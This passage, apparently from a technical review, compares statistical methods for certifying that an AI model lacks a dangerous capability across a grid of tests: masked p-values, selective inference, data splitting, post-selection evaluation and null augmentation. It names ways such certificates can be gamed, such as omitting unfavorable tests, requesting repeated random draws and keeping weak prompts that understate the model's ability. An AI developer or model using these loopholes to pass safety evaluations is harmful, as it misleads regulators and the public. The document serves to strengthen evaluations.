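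This masking formula can make very large p-values look small. The basic hacking test has a p-value of 0.98, as one would expect from a model well above the threshold, but its masked value is the smallest in the grid. Duan and colleagues propose an alternative, the "railway" function, which replaces 1 − P with P − p* in the formula for large p-values. Basic hacking would then have a masked value of 0.0245, close to the maximum, and the analyst would drop it at once. In their simulations, the railway function gained power as the true nulls moved further from the threshold, while the original formula lost power. But the railway function also makes moderate p-values look small. Intermediate AI research, with a p-value of 0.09, would have a masked value of 0.0017. The railway function therefore suits a grid in which the model is far above the threshold in some domains, but the original is better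 if the model is close to it.

The analyst also chooses p*. With a smaller value, more bits of −1 can remain, but each test must provide stronger evidence. The table assumes α = 0.05 and a threshold rate of 1%.

| p* | Bits of −1 that may remain | Clean trials needed for h = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 299 |
| 0.025 | 1 | 368 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 459 |
| 0.005 | 9 | 528 |
| 0.0025 | 19 | 597 |

With p* at 0.05, the procedure amounts to testing in a fixed order, except that the analyst can use the masked values to work out the order. Duan and colleagues suggest setting p* to about α/2 by default, and lower when the real effects are strong. For twelve tests, Bonferroni requires 546 clean trials per test, so the default reduces the number of trials by about a third in the best case.

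That saving is hard to achieve in full. A harmless model with a true success rate of 0.1% gets through 368 trials without a success only 69% of the time. If it lacks six of the capabilities, about two of those six tests will have a bit of −1. Only one of these may remain, so the analyst has to guess which tests they are. The method therefore works best with tests that are already powerful.

### Where the guarantee fails

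The analyst must not have seen the results in any other form. If she has read the transcripts, she knows which tests the model passed, and the masking is worthless. Her outside knowledge has to come from sources such as earlier models or practice tasks. Inside a company, the engineers who run the tests see the scores as they arrive, which is a good reason to have an outside custodian run them. The custodian can publish a commitment to the p-values before sending out the masked versions, so that nobody can suspect they were changed later.

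Coarse p-values cause a less obvious failure. A test with few trials has only a few possible p-values, and the analyst can calculate them all. After 368 trials with a 1% threshold, a clean run gives P = 0.0248. The only other p-value with the same masked value is about 0.034, which no number of successes can produce, so she knows that a masked value of 0.0248 means a clean run. If she kept only the clean tests, a model at the threshold in all twelve domains would get at least one false certificate 26% of the time.

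Duan and colleagues state the condition that rules this out. At a true null, each small p-value must be no more probable than the large one that shares its masked value. A coarse test can meet the condition if the custodian adds a random number that spreads each possible p-value evenly over the gap below it. A run of 459 trials with no successes would then give a p-value anywhere between 0 and 0.0099, and a run with one success would give one between 0.0099 and 0.056. Chance then affects the verdict, since about a third of runs with one success would get a hidden bit of +1 and the rest a −1. The custodian should draw the random numbers only once, because a developer that could ask for another draw would keep asking until it got a favorable one.

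The proof also assumes that the p-values for the capabilities the model has are independent. Suppose the grid consists of six pairs of tests, and both tests in a pair use the same attempts. The analyst can drop one test from each pair, read its p-value, and keep the other test only if that p-value was good. A model exactly at the threshold on every test would then get a false certificate 14% of the time. Using separate tasks and attempts for each test avoids this problem. The method is unsuitable for uplift trials that measure several outcomes on the same people, because the p-values are not independent.

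Masking does not protect against evaluations being left out of the grid. If a developer runs 40 tests and gives the custodian only the 12 with the smallest p-values, the hidden bits are no longer fair draws and the 4.9% limit no longer holds. The custodian therefore has to agree on the grid before testing starts.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on simulations and genetic data, not on AI models. One simulation had 900 tests in a square grid, with 21 real effects forming a disc. A program that shrank the candidate region from its edges found more of the effects than the Šidák correction, and its advantage was larger than in a grid of 100 tests. On data covering 33,469 genes, the method rejected between 1,613 and 1,681 hypotheses at a 10% familywise error rate, compared with 1,552 for another method that uses side information. The simulations allowed an error rate of 20%, which is far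 too lenient for an absence claim. Duan and colleagues also concede that Holm's procedure might do well if the analyst gave each test an appropriate weight in advance.

### Splitting the data or correcting for the choice

Data splitting is a blunter form of masking in which analysts choose tests using one part of the data and run them on another. Any correction then has to cover only the chosen tests. The justification is easy to explain to outsiders, but Fithian and colleagues point out that splitting may be impossible when the observations depend on one another, as in a time series.

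Selective inference keeps more of the data because it discards as evidence only the information used to choose the test. The analyst asks how surprising the full results would be among only the cases where she would have chosen to run that test.

An example shows how much evidence can remain. An evaluator runs 100 trials in each of several domains and continues only where the model succeeds at most twice. In one domain it never succeeds, and it doesn't succeed in 210 further trials either. The threshold rate is 1%. Treating all 310 trials as if there had been no selection gives a p-value of 0.99^310, or 0.044. Using only the later trials, as splitting requires, gives 0.99^210, or 0.12. A model at the threshold would get past the first stage 92% of the time, so the selective p-value is

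0.044 / 0.92 ≈ 0.048

and the evaluator can certify absence at the 5% level, which splitting would not have allowed. A stricter first stage leaves less to use. If the evaluator continued only after 100 clean trials, a model at the threshold would get through 37% of the time, and the selective p-value would be 0.12, exactly as with splitting.

Fithian and colleagues prove that splitting the data wastes information under general conditions. But an evaluator who continued with "the promising domains", without an exact selection rule, can't calculate the probability of selection to divide by, so she has to split the data. The interactive test doesn't require an exact rule, and the analyst can reason as informally as she likes provided she doesn't see the hidden bits.

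### Evaluating set-ups after choosing them

Evaluators sometimes want a full description of a model's performance, not only a verdict. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) considers an evaluator who compares many configurations of a system, keeps the promising ones, and describes each one using the same data. For a dangerous capability, a configuration might be a prompt and a set of tools, and the measurement might be the amount of compute a successful attack uses. After selection, an ordinary 95% confidence band for the distribution of that amount is too optimistic.

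Their method limits the false coverage rate, the expected share of the chosen configurations whose band fails to contain the true distribution. When the evaluator fixes the number of choices in advance, the same data can be used both to choose configurations and to compute their bands. For example, in one experiment the researchers tested 43 ways of getting a language model to write database queries and kept the 30 with the lowest average loss. If each of the 43 bands has at most a 7% chance of failing, then on average at most three fail. Even if all three were among the 30 chosen, only 10% of the chosen bands would be wrong. The method of Farzaneh and Simeone uses e-values to extend this guarantee to any selection rule, including one where the number of choices depends on the data.

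The extension widens the bands. Under their formula, with 30 of 43 configurations chosen and a 10% limit, reusing the data gives narrower bands than splitting only if splitting would leave less than about half of the data for evaluation. In the database experiment, the splits left between 20% and 40%, and reuse gave narrower bands throughout. Splitting may be better for an evaluator who needs only a little data to choose configurations and can save most of it for the evaluation.

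A guarantee that holds only on average over the chosen configurations is weak support for a claim that a capability is absent, for the same reason that a false discovery rate is. If the evaluator keeps only one configuration out of 43, the short argument becomes a Bonferroni correction for 43. The method's bands also describe only the chosen configurations, which may not elicit the model's full ability. A developer that keeps the weakest prompts therefore gets bands that are correct for those prompts but may understate what the model can do.

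| Method | What the analyst can see before choosing | What it limits | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data splitting | The first part of the data | The error of tests on the second part | Independent parts |
| Selective inference | Whatever a stated rule uses | The error rate among the chosen tests | Knowing the exact rule |
| Interactive test | Masked values, and the full results of dropped tests | The chance of any false certification | Independent tests and fine-grained p-values |
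| Post-selection evaluation | All the data | The average share of wrong bands among those chosen | A full count of the candidates |

### How much power masking costs

Hiding information usually makes real effects harder to find. In *Power of masking methods for adaptive testing*, Chakraborty, Lee and Katsevich (2026) calculated how much harder for two kinds of masking, using a simplified mathematical model. In that model, each test has several measurements, and all the real effects point in one unknown direction, which the analyst has to learn from the data. For instance, a biology evaluation might record accuracy, completeness and speed, and a capable AI model might improve all three in a fixed proportion.

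In data splitting, the analyst learns the direction from one part of the data and tests on the other. The alternative, null augmentation, adds results for which the null hypothesis is certainly true and hides which ones they are. The analyst learns the direction from the mixture, scores every result, and then compares the real results with the added ones. For an absence test, the added results would come from a model exactly at the threshold, and a computer can simulate them.

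Null augmentation was more powerful than splitting when both learned the direction equally well, because it uses the full data to score each test. With the right number of added results, its power approached that of an ideal method that hides nothing and corrects perfectly for reusing the data. Splitting was less powerful than that ideal even at its best setting, because each step uses only part of the data. Chakraborty and colleagues calculated, for an approximation of null augmentation, that the best number of added results grows roughly with the square root of the number of tests, and their simulations supported this.

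These results are for very large numbers of tests, normally distributed data and control of the false discovery rate, and they don't carry over well to a grid of twelve capabilities. A comparison with k added results can't give a p-value below 1/(k + 1), so a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests requires at least 239 added results. The real tests would then make up less than 5% of the mixture, and the analyst could learn very little from it. Masked p-values avoid this problem because they add nothing to the data, but the analysis does not cover them, and how much power they lose on a small grid is still unknown.
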